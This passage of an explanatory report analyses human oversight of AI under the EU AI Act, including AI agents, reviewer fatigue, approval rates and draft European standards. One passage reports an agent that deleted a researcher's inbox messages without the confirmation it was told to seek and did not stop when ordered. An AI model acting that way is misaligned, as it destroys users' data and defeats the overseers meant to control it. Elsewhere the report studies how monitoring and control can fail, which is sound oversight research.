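| How bad an uncaught error is, compared with a wrong override | Errors she should catch (of 200) | Correct recommendations she should accept overturning (of 9,800) |
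|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 27 | 13 |
| 10 times as bad | 109 | 363 |
| 50 times as bad | 166 | about 1,700 |

The caseworker, the software and the files are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how bad an uncaught error is compared with overturning a correct recommendation, and the calculation can't supply that number. If the two are equally bad, she can at best reduce the mistakes from 200 to 186, which hardly justifies her salary. If an uncaught error is 50 times as bad, she should overturn more than one in six correct recommendations.

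### Where the weight comes from

For social aid, the weight depends on the direction of the mistake. If the caseworker turns a correct grant into a refusal, she harms the family as much as an uncaught wrongful refusal would, so the ratio is about one. If she turns a correct refusal into a grant, the agency pays someone who doesn't qualify. Many people would consider this far less serious, but they would disagree about how much less, and data on caseworkers would not settle that disagreement.

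In medicine, decision curve analysis is a practical way to get people to state such weights. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, a doctor chooses the level of risk at which a patient should get treatment. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk of disease counts an unnecessary treatment as one-ninth as bad as a necessary treatment is good. An agency could similarly ask how high the chance of error must be before a caseworker should override a recommendation. A threshold of 50% means counting both mistakes as equally bad, and the break-even ratio of 4.1 corresponds to a threshold of about 20%. Most managers would probably find this question easier than putting a figure on a wrongful refusal.

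Assessors must also choose what to compare the overseer with. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with the help of an AI that got steadily worse. They propose two possible criteria for success: people with AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people alone. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they failed the first criterion. When the AI got worse, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it, meeting the first criterion but not the second.

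Once someone sets a reliability target, the amount of human review needed to reach it can be measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An assessor could use such figures to compare the systems, but not to justify a target of 76% rather than 95%.

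### Error rates that nobody can observe

The worked example assumes that 200 recommendations are wrong. In practice, as *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) notes, there is often no reliable record of the right answer to compare a human decision against. The decision also affects which errors are found. A later audit may reveal that someone who received aid didn't qualify, but an agency rarely investigates whether the people it refused would have qualified.

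*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agency can measure the effect of a software recommendation on wrongful refusals without knowing the total number of them. Suppose the agency picks at random which half of its applications come with the recommendation, and caseworkers decide all of them. Both halves then contain about the same number of eligible applicants. If caseworkers who see the recommendation grant aid to 100 fewer eligible people, they must have wrongly refused about 100 more. For a comparison with the software deciding alone, the method usually gives only a range for the difference in wrongful refusals.

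Error rates also go out of date. The AI in the heart sound experiment went from 90% right to always wrong within 40 recordings, but only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that it had become less reliable. An agency that relied on staff to report changes in the software's error rate could keep using the old figure for a long time.

### No agreed truth about fairness

Signal detection can be applied only if there is a fact about which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues accept that, for unfair outputs, someone has to choose a standard first. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) add in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

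For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants from one district qualify for aid, and 600 of 1,000 from another. Software that made no factual mistakes would approve 80% and 60%, which is unfair by a standard of equal approval rates. An overseer who brought both districts to 70% would refuse 100 eligible people and approve 100 ineligible ones. These 200 overrides are corrections under the equal-rates standard but mistakes if judged by eligibility, so the same decisions could give her a very high or very low detection rate.

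The Joint Research Centre also had to make this choice, and in its hiring and lending experiment it defined a "fair" model as one that ignores protected characteristics (EU Policy Lab, 2024). That definition is reasonable, but a model that ignores nationality can still use information correlated with it.

### Rare disasters and harms without a price

Multiplying probability by severity works best for frequent, moderate harms. Suppose a fault in an insulin pump kills a sleeping wearer once in a million nights, or once in ten million. With 100,000 wearers, that is about 37 deaths a year or about 4. A trial with 300 wearers over 90 nights would very probably see no deaths in either case, so the manufacturer would have to guess the probability, and the expected number of deaths could change tenfold depending on the guess. Expected harm also doesn't show whether injuries happen all at once. A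 faulty update that injures 1,000 wearers in one night can have the same expected harm as 1,000 separate faults over ten years, but hospitals would find it much harder to treat 1,000 people in one night.

Srivastava and Sah's own estimate for a rare disaster is flawed. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Srivastava and Sah divide this loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and an assumed 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and conclude that the failure probability was about 98%. This treats the loss from a single event as an average loss, which would make any disaster with a loss near the maximum appear to have been almost certain.

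Harms to rights are also difficult to include in the calculation. The $50,000 in the credit example consists of regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, so an applicant's own loss counts only if it leads to one of these. This method would work even worse for a benefits agency, which saves money when a family is wrongly refused and never appeals. One could instead price the family's loss by adding up missed rent and medical bills, but it is much harder to price being treated as a fraudster or being refused because of one's nationality. If such treatment violates a right, many people would also deny that any savings elsewhere could make up for it.

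### Overseers whose performance changes

Detection rates depend on working conditions, so an agency can't treat them as fixed properties of its staff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the capacity for oversight depends on reviewers' workload.

If a heavier caseload reduced the caseworker's detection rate from 60% to 40%, she would correct only 80 errors. With wrong overrides still at 5%, her review would help only if an uncaught error were more than about 6.1 times as bad as a wrong override, up from 4.1. A calculation based on a quiet pilot month could therefore be wrong for a busy month. More accurate software would also change the result. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the highest acceptable wrong override rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%. This assumes she would still catch 60% of errors, although she might become less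 alert as errors became rarer.

### Ruling out designs without agreeing on the weight

Some oversight designs are worse than others no matter how the different kinds of error are weighted. Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of incorrect recommendations and wrongly override 5% of correct ones when the file is shown next to the recommendation, but catch 40% and wrongly override 6% when they have to click to open it. The second design is worse on both measures, so an agency can reject it without deciding how bad a wrongful refusal is.

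More often, one design catches more errors and the other causes fewer wrong overrides. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests comparing options only over the range of weights relevant to the decision. An agency might agree only that an uncaught error is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a wrong override. Across that whole range, reviewing all 10,000 recommendations would be better than no review, since the break-even ratio is 4.1. If the agreed range were 1 to 3, the review would always be worse than no review. The agency would have to settle the weight more precisely or improve the review only if the range included 4.1, as a range of 2 to 10 does.

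Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge's decisions in 1,891 real bail cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, with those of a risk score that recommended either cash bail or release without payment. They varied the weight of an unnecessary cash bail, relative to a wrongful release, from 0.01 to 100. The judge was better than the score at every weight from 0.35 upwards if the aim was to prevent new violent crime, and from 1.63 upwards if it was to make sure people came to court. Below these weights the results were inconclusive, and the researchers could not show that the score alone was better at any weight. People who disagree quite strongly about bail could therefore still agree not to let this score decide by itself.

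The same arithmetic can be used to find a better design. Suppose all 200 errors in the worked example are wrongful refusals, and the software recommends refusing 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants. If the caseworker reviews only the refusals, at the same rates as before, she still corrects 120 errors but wrongly overrides only 90 correct recommendations. That makes 170 mistakes in total, compared with 570 when she reviews everything and 200 when she reviews nothing. All 90 wrong overrides give aid to people who don't qualify, so none leaves an eligible family without income.

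## What if the system is too fast or too busy for a person to oversee?

A caseworker can review 2,000 refusals if her agency gives her the time. Some systems act before anyone could look at a decision, and others make more decisions than an organisation could pay staff to read. As with the insulin pump, these systems' autonomy and speed seem to call for more oversight under Article 14(3), but also make it harder for a person to provide.

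*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and operators stayed on to monitor them. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If engineers can fully specify the rules for a decision, the computer applies them faster and more precisely than a person, and takes more factors into account. The operator can't check in real time whether it is following the rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle which results are acceptable.

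People also can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, even if they are highly motivated. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators lose skills they no longer use, but they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need those skills most. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

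Bainbridge's argument is weaker when the overseer has information that the computer lacks. A caseworker may be worse than the software at adding up income, but still know about an eviction notice that isn't in the software's data.

### Too little time, too many decisions, too little understanding

A system can be hard to oversee for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

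The first problem is that a person may have too little time to react. Bainbridge gives the example of a pressurised water nuclear reactor, where some failures develop within seconds and without warning. Adding operators wouldn't help, because none of them could react soon enough.

A caseworker with 400 recommendations a day has a different problem, because she has time to read any one of them but not all. More staff or fewer cases would solve this.

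More time or staff doesn't help an overseer who can't judge what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a program that asks its user to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The request is short and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Spending longer on the request doesn't tell the user what that code does unless they open the script.

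### AI agents and Article 14(4)

AI agents can present all three obstacles at once. They pursue a goal through many linked actions, choosing the steps and using other software. An agent that handled benefit applications might request documents, look up tax records, calculate income and send a letter. If it looked up the wrong tax year, the income calculation and the letter could both look correct and still be wrong.

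Whether an AI agent is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its use. For high-risk agents, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish, in which overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and it is technically feasible to stop the agent or reverse its actions. Agents may work at superhuman speed and hand tasks to other agents, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An emergency shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult for a system that meets new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible.

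The point about shutdowns applies mainly to automatic ones. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers, but does have to notice the problem in time, and the button has to work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. A control outside the agent that cut off its access to the inbox would not have depended on the agent following an instruction, but it could not have restored messages the agent had already permanently deleted.

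Gardhouse and colleagues also see gaps in the duties the Act gives providers and deployers. Providers often build agents on another company's model, and the Act may not require that company to disclose enough for the provider to explain the agent's behaviour to overseers. They also doubt that deployers have a clear duty to set up complex oversight mechanisms, even if the provider specifies them. This is a narrow reading of Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, but a deployer could try to rely on it.

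### How developers oversee agents in practice

Most evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development. Coding agents usually aren't classed as high-risk, but their users face the same problems of speed and volume, and tend to know more about software than a caseworker does.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the task with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect this was because developers split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Skipping the monitoring may be sensible for such tasks, but it would be riskier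 with an agent that works for hours.

When reviewing results, developers also skimmed, assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language that was new to them after checking that every line "looked legit". But another read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

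Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Later studies suggest that users often don't look closely at these requests, even though the requests appear to keep a human in the loop. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, in which 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

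Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review permission requests less closely and didn't compensate with more safeguards, whereas Article 14(3) calls for more oversight as autonomy increases. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are self-reported, and the survey can't establish causation.

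The number of requests is probably part of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

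*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Experienced users may be replacing approval of each action with intervention while the agent works. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that these users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

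### When more requests make oversight worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. Software scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly for a certain number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, but lowering it too far sends the reviewer so many actions that their judgment becomes less reliable.

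| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people, and deliberately chose many difficult actions. But if reviewers tire at all like this, even a request with an obvious answer uses up attention that a later request may need. A provider that added requests to look more compliant could end up with less effective oversight.

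### Limits set beforehand

A limit that the system can't exceed works at any speed and doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Developers give agents lists of forbidden actions, or run them in a closed environment where they can do little damage. These limits only protect against dangers that somebody has foreseen and been willing to rule out.

Yan found that people are reluctant to do so. In an experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those an AI model passed to them. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

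The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, the second 54%, and the third, which set rules, only 40%. Members of the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The comparison is weaker because Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and because some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. For example, everyone in the third group who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm the flight agreed.

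Article 14(1) requires that high-risk AI systems can be overseen "by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". A fixed limit on its own hardly meets this requirement, because people set it beforehand and nobody has to be present when it takes effect. Article 14(3) allows providers to build measures into the system, but the purpose of those measures is to let people oversee it. A limit serves that purpose better if reaching it also halts the system and alerts someone.

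### Alerts for selected cases

A person who responds to an alert is overseeing the system during use, but only in the cases that software selects. Selecting the right cases doesn't ensure that the person makes the right decision. In Yan's second group, the AI model sent participants all seven unrequested actions and only three others, but participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. The requests described these actions neutrally, without saying that nobody had asked for them. Participants might have rejected more of them if the alerts had given the reason for the interruption.

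Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. She also describes how automatic control can hide a fault from an ordinary alarm by correcting for it, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large to correct. The alarm therefore has to respond to unusual corrections as well as bad readings. If the failure takes only seconds, even a perfect alarm may come too late for a person to act.

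### Reviewing samples and totals

The words "during the period in which they are in use" don't require someone to see each decision before it takes effect. A system may be in use for years, and a person who reviews its results every week, with the power to change or stop it, is arguably overseeing it during that period. This is the systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. Weekly review is less useful for meeting point (d) of Article 14(4), under which an overseer must be able to override the output in a particular situation, because it can't prevent a payment that went out earlier in the week.

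Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a week, 2% of them wrong, and a caseworker checks a random sample of 200. She can expect to find about 4 errors. If a software fault raised the error rate to 6%, she could expect to find about 12, enough to raise suspicion. But the other 9,800 decisions would contain about 588 errors, and the affected families would have to wait until the agency found and corrected those errors.

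Reviewing related actions together may also help when there are too many to review one by one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that an agent should complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such displays were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Sampling an agent's actions later requires a record of them, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agent actions.

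Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the skills needed to do it. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An agency could reduce that problem by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and removing those errors before they take effect, though a reviewer might then mistake a real error for a test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance.

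One objection to their view is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Explanations help, but reading them takes attention too, and a tired reviewer may skim them like everything else.

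### Slowing the system or not deploying it

Bainbridge writes that if an operator must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a rate, and by methods and criteria, that the operator can follow. This may be less efficient, but unlike the other responses, it keeps a person able to judge each decision while the system is in use. It may also remove most of the reason for buying an agent that is sold on its ability to work alone.

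A provider can choose to slow down only the decisions that matter most. For example, benefits software could pay approved claims immediately but hold every refusal until a caseworker has read the file. The delay adds no oversight if a refusal waits three days in a queue and then goes out unread.

For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge advises installing a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. She would therefore accept a process too fast for a person to intervene, provided the automatic protection was good enough. Article 14(1), read literally, is stricter because it requires that people can effectively oversee every high-risk system. A provider that could not achieve this would have to keep the system off the market, even if its automatic protection was excellent.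 The provider could reply that effective oversight doesn't mean catching every failure in real time, and that alerts and later review are commensurate with what a person can do. Without an interpretation like this, the Act would rule out systems that are safer than the people they replace.

### What this means for the insulin pump

For the pump's wearer, the main obstacles to oversight are too little time at night and too many adjustments, rather than too little understanding. Stopping the pump after an overdose prevents more insulin from going in, but it can't remove what the pump has already delivered.

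A dose limit protects a sleeping wearer without waking anyone. It should apply to the total over several hours as well as to each dose, since many small permitted doses can add up to a dangerous amount. This protection is essential, but the manufacturer would struggle to present it as oversight by a natural person during use.

An alarm that wakes the wearer or a parent has a better claim to count as oversight, and Bainbridge's point about hidden faults applies to its design. If a tube slowly became blocked, the pump might keep glucose steady for a while by repeatedly raising the dose it tries to deliver. An alarm based on glucose alone would not sound until the pump could no longer compensate. One that also responded to unusual dosing would give earlier warning. Whoever wakes up then has to know what to do, and a wearer who has relied on the pump for years may be out of practice at working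 out a dose by hand, so occasional drills would help.

Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers carry out reviews while the pump is in use, but not in time to help someone whose glucose is falling tonight.

Slowing the pump overnight makes little sense. If it adjusted the dose every hour instead of every five minutes, a sleeping wearer still couldn't review the adjustments, and the pump would react later to falling glucose. Asking an awake wearer to confirm a large mealtime dose is more reasonable. Keeping the pump off the market would send wearers back to dosing by hand, which is also dangerous at night, so it would be justified only if the pump were more dangerous than manual dosing.

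The best arrangement is probably a firm limit, an alarm that leaves time to act, and regular review of the totals. If the wearer sleeps through the alarm, the limit and the preset background dose have to be enough by themselves, so the manufacturer should test them assuming that nobody wakes up.

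## What do the draft European standard and official guidance ask for?

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks it as a draft). The draft describes three kinds of oversight measure. One is continuous monitoring. An alarm that wakes the pump's wearer is an example of the second, and a clinic's quarterly look at the data is an example of the third. If the European Commission accepts the final version, providers who follow it will get a presumption of conformity with the oversight requirements it covers.

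Judging by its headings, the draft sets out steps for a provider to choose oversight measures and record the choice, rather than setting an amount of oversight. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended this approach soon after the AI Act entered into force. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that it may be impossible to prescribe oversight measures in advance for every AI system, so the standard should specify how providers select, implement and test them. It also recommends that the results be verifiable and that tests of whether the measures reduce risk involve people "as required".

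### From part of a chapter to a separate standard

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. In February 2026, human oversight was still in a combined draft with logging and transparency, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports. In March, oversight and transparency shared a draft, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the end of May, oversight had its own draft. The three subjects can now go to a vote separately, so a dispute about logging need not delay the rules on oversight.

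The draft then went to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The German body, DIN, released it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result.

If the vote was positive, the standard can be published quite soon. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exceptional rule from October 2025 that lets the AI Act standards skip the usual second vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry can then be addressed only in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but a flaw that a hospital or a trade union pointed out in September could remain in the first published version.

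If the vote was negative, the committee has to revise the draft and hold a formal vote. That happened to EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI providers. According to ETUC, its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and the draft had too few national members in favour, representing too small a share of the population. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard had passed and become the first published standard supporting the AI Act.

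Publication doesn't yet give a presumption of conformity. The Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law, then submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 reached that stage on 14 October 2026. This was eight and a half months after its failed enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach it in late June 2027, and providers of benefits software would have about five months before their duties start in December.

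Those providers will probably also need the risk management standard, because the oversight draft builds on risk management. The risk management standard is currently due to be published on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Most people affected by high-risk AI systems will never see the draft standards, because working versions are confidential and the German edition of the enquiry draft costs at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

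### A method that starts with the time available to react

DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which consists of headings without the requirements under them. The order of the headings suggests that a provider would work roughly like this:

1. identify risk scenarios, meaning the ways in which using the system could lead to harm;
2. establish the reaction timeframe, presumably how long a person has to prevent the harm in each scenario;
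3. select oversight measures and document them;
4. deal with scenarios in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible;
5. deal with overload and conflict, which probably covers overseers who have too many tasks or incompatible ones;
6. review who is responsible for what.

The measures fall into three categories. In retrospective review, a person examines results afterwards. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the system or a monitoring tool alerts them. In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs. The invented entries below show how a provider might use the categories for the aid system and the pump.

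| Scenario | Time to react | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes the aid software refuse more eligible families | Weeks, though families lose income meanwhile | Retrospective review of a sample every week |
| The aid software refuses a family whose records contradict each other | Days, if the agency holds the letter | Alert to a caseworker |
| The pump's sensor slowly becomes less accurate | Days or weeks | Retrospective review by the clinic |
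| The wearer's glucose starts falling at night | Perhaps less than an hour | Alarm for the wearer or a parent |
| A fault releases a very large dose at once | None | Built-in dose limit, because nobody can intervene in time |

A single system can therefore need several kinds of oversight. The pump, for example, can have separate measures for its slow and fast failures. The ladder reading of "commensurate" instead assigns each system one human role according to its overall risk.

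The provider then has to choose what counts as commensurate oversight and justify that choice in writing. An assessor could ask which scenarios the pump's manufacturer considered, how it estimated the time to react, and why it thought an alarm would be enough. These questions are much easier to answer than whether the pump's oversight is commensurate in general. A provider can still thoroughly document a poor choice, such as one that overlooks the scenario in which the wearer sleeps through the alarm.

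The draft also has a clause on limiting residual risk when the deployer carries out the measures. This could be one of its most important restrictions, because Article 14(3) lets a software company leave much of the checking to the agency. A limit on the risk the company may pass on would force it to fix more of its system's weaknesses itself. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it can regulate what the company supplies but has little control over how many caseworkers the agency employs.

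The draft standard may go further than the Act on automation bias. The Act asks only for awareness, while the draft has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The testing clause is probably more useful, because a warning did little to change people's behaviour in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment.

Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. The distinctions matter because some outputs can't be reversed. A caseworker can disregard a recommendation, replace it with a different decision, or reverse a refusal after the letter has gone out. The pump's wearer can override a planned dose but can't reverse it once it has been delivered.

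### What the headings leave open

The contents page doesn't show whether the draft sets numerical limits, such as a minimum detection rate or a maximum workload. The only table it lists is in an annex and matches the draft's clauses to the AI Act, so the draft probably has no matrix that turns a risk score into a required level of oversight. The six steps from risk scenarios to the review of responsibilities take up about two pages. Both clauses on automation bias fit on one page with the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure, although they could refer to one elsewhere.

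The headings also don't show how a provider should weigh the three reference points in Article 14(3). Risk has its own clauses, and the time to react is part of the context of use, but no heading mentions the level of autonomy. The text may cover autonomy. If it doesn't, a provider could follow every step without deciding whether software that only "recommends" counts as autonomous when staff accept nearly all its recommendations.

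It is also unclear how the draft would classify a caseworker's approval of each recommendation. Such approval is neither retrospective review nor a response to an alert, and it fits continuous monitoring only loosely. The draft clearly provides for advance approval only for remote biometric identification, where it calls for a technical barrier to block unreviewed matches. For the aid system, approval might fall under the general clause on measures or the clause on overrides.

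For the pump, the most important question is what the draft requires if real-time intervention is infeasible. The heading is compatible with three answers. The draft could require stronger technical safeguards instead, which would be the compensation reading. It could require only that the provider record why nobody can intervene, or it could rule out the use altogether.

Few people who know the text have commented on it publicly. The closest is VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a February expert article from the German electrical engineering association that describes the earlier combined draft. VDE expected guidance on how oversight interacts with risk management, on building measures into the system, on measures for deployers, on biometric identification and on the instructions for use. All these topics reappear in the headings of the separate draft, so the split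 seems to have preserved the basic plan. VDE only repeats that the amount of oversight depends on risk, autonomy and context.

### The Spanish guide: a person approves each decision

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), offers more concrete advice in a guide dated 10 December 2025. The guide came out of a pilot in which companies tried the AI Act's requirements with the authorities. It isn't binding and is meant to help organisations until harmonised standards are available. Its two running examples are an automatic system for granting aid and a smart insulin pump.

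The guide explains each paragraph of Article 14, but for paragraph 3 it covers only the division of tasks between provider and deployer. The provider supplies measures that help people monitor the system, and the deployer implements them. The guide quotes the word "commensurate" without explaining it. It also omits the half of the paragraph about measures that the provider builds into the system, such as a dose limit, which may leave the deployer nothing to implement.

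In place of a scale, the guide recommends a set of measures for high-risk systems generally:

- **Explanations for each audience.** Aid officials should see how accurate the system's predictions are and whether it treats similar families alike. Families should learn why it refused them and what would have changed the result.
- **A monitoring interface** that people without technical training can use as well as engineers.
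- **A governance model**, which includes clear procedures, regular risk assessments, and training with an evaluation to check that people have understood it.
- **A "forced error" mode**, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its users notice them.
- **A defined human role**, with a way to deactivate the system immediately.

AESIA's guide describes a forced error mode, which plants errors in a system's output to test whether staff catch them. For example, an aid official might see a proposed amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and would have to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. But the guide makes the mode optional and sets no pass mark,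 so an agency whose staff missed half of the planted errors couldn't tell from the guide whether to go ahead.

The guide's view of the human role comes close to the ladder reading. It says a person usually needs to validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. Letting the system act first and people reverse the result later is "not particularly recommended", because the harm may be hard to undo. The draft standard, by contrast, includes retrospective review among its normal categories.

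This advice suits the aid system fairly well. In the example, an official considers applications one by one and checks each proposed amount against the family's economic and social information. A caseworker who approves 400 recommendations a day without opening the files would not be doing this, but the guide sets no caseload limit that would stop her agency from assigning her that many.

In the guide's pump example, the pump proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient then administers it. That makes the device closer to a prescription assistant than to a pump that sets its own doses, which is the difficult case and one the guide does not cover. If the same rule applied to a pump that sets its own doses, a doctor would have to approve every adjustment for each patient, even at night.

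The guide acknowledges that people can't always supervise closely. Its introduction states that, other things being equal, the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance need to be. This is the compensation reading again, but the guide doesn't explain what it would mean for the pump.

The guide also leaves the choice of human role to the deployer, while the provider only has to make each option technically possible. This fits awkwardly with Article 14(3), under which the provider identifies the oversight measures before sale. An understaffed agency has an obvious reason to choose the lighter option. Under the guide, it should document the role it has chosen, but there is no express requirement to show that the choice matches the risk, as there probably would be for a provider under the draft standard. The system does have to record both the action it proposed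 and the one the person finally took, which would help to expose a bad choice because an inspector could see how often staff disagree with the system.

### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance without legal effect

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also working on ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems. National members voted on the draft until 19 February 2026, according to ETUC. Luxembourg's standards office still listed it as under development in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

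Providers may find it useful for ideas, especially while the European standard is unfinished, but it won't give them a presumption of conformity. The JRC explains that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't do that. The JRC also warns that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the system, whereas the AI Act protects the people the system affects. These aims can conflict, for example in a benefits agency, which can save money by wrongly refusing claims.

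## How is oversight tested before sale and checked in use?

Under the draft standard, the provider chooses oversight measures and writes down its reasons. The aid system's provider then has to check for itself that the measures work, whereas the insulin pump's manufacturer also has to satisfy an outside body.

### Who assesses which system

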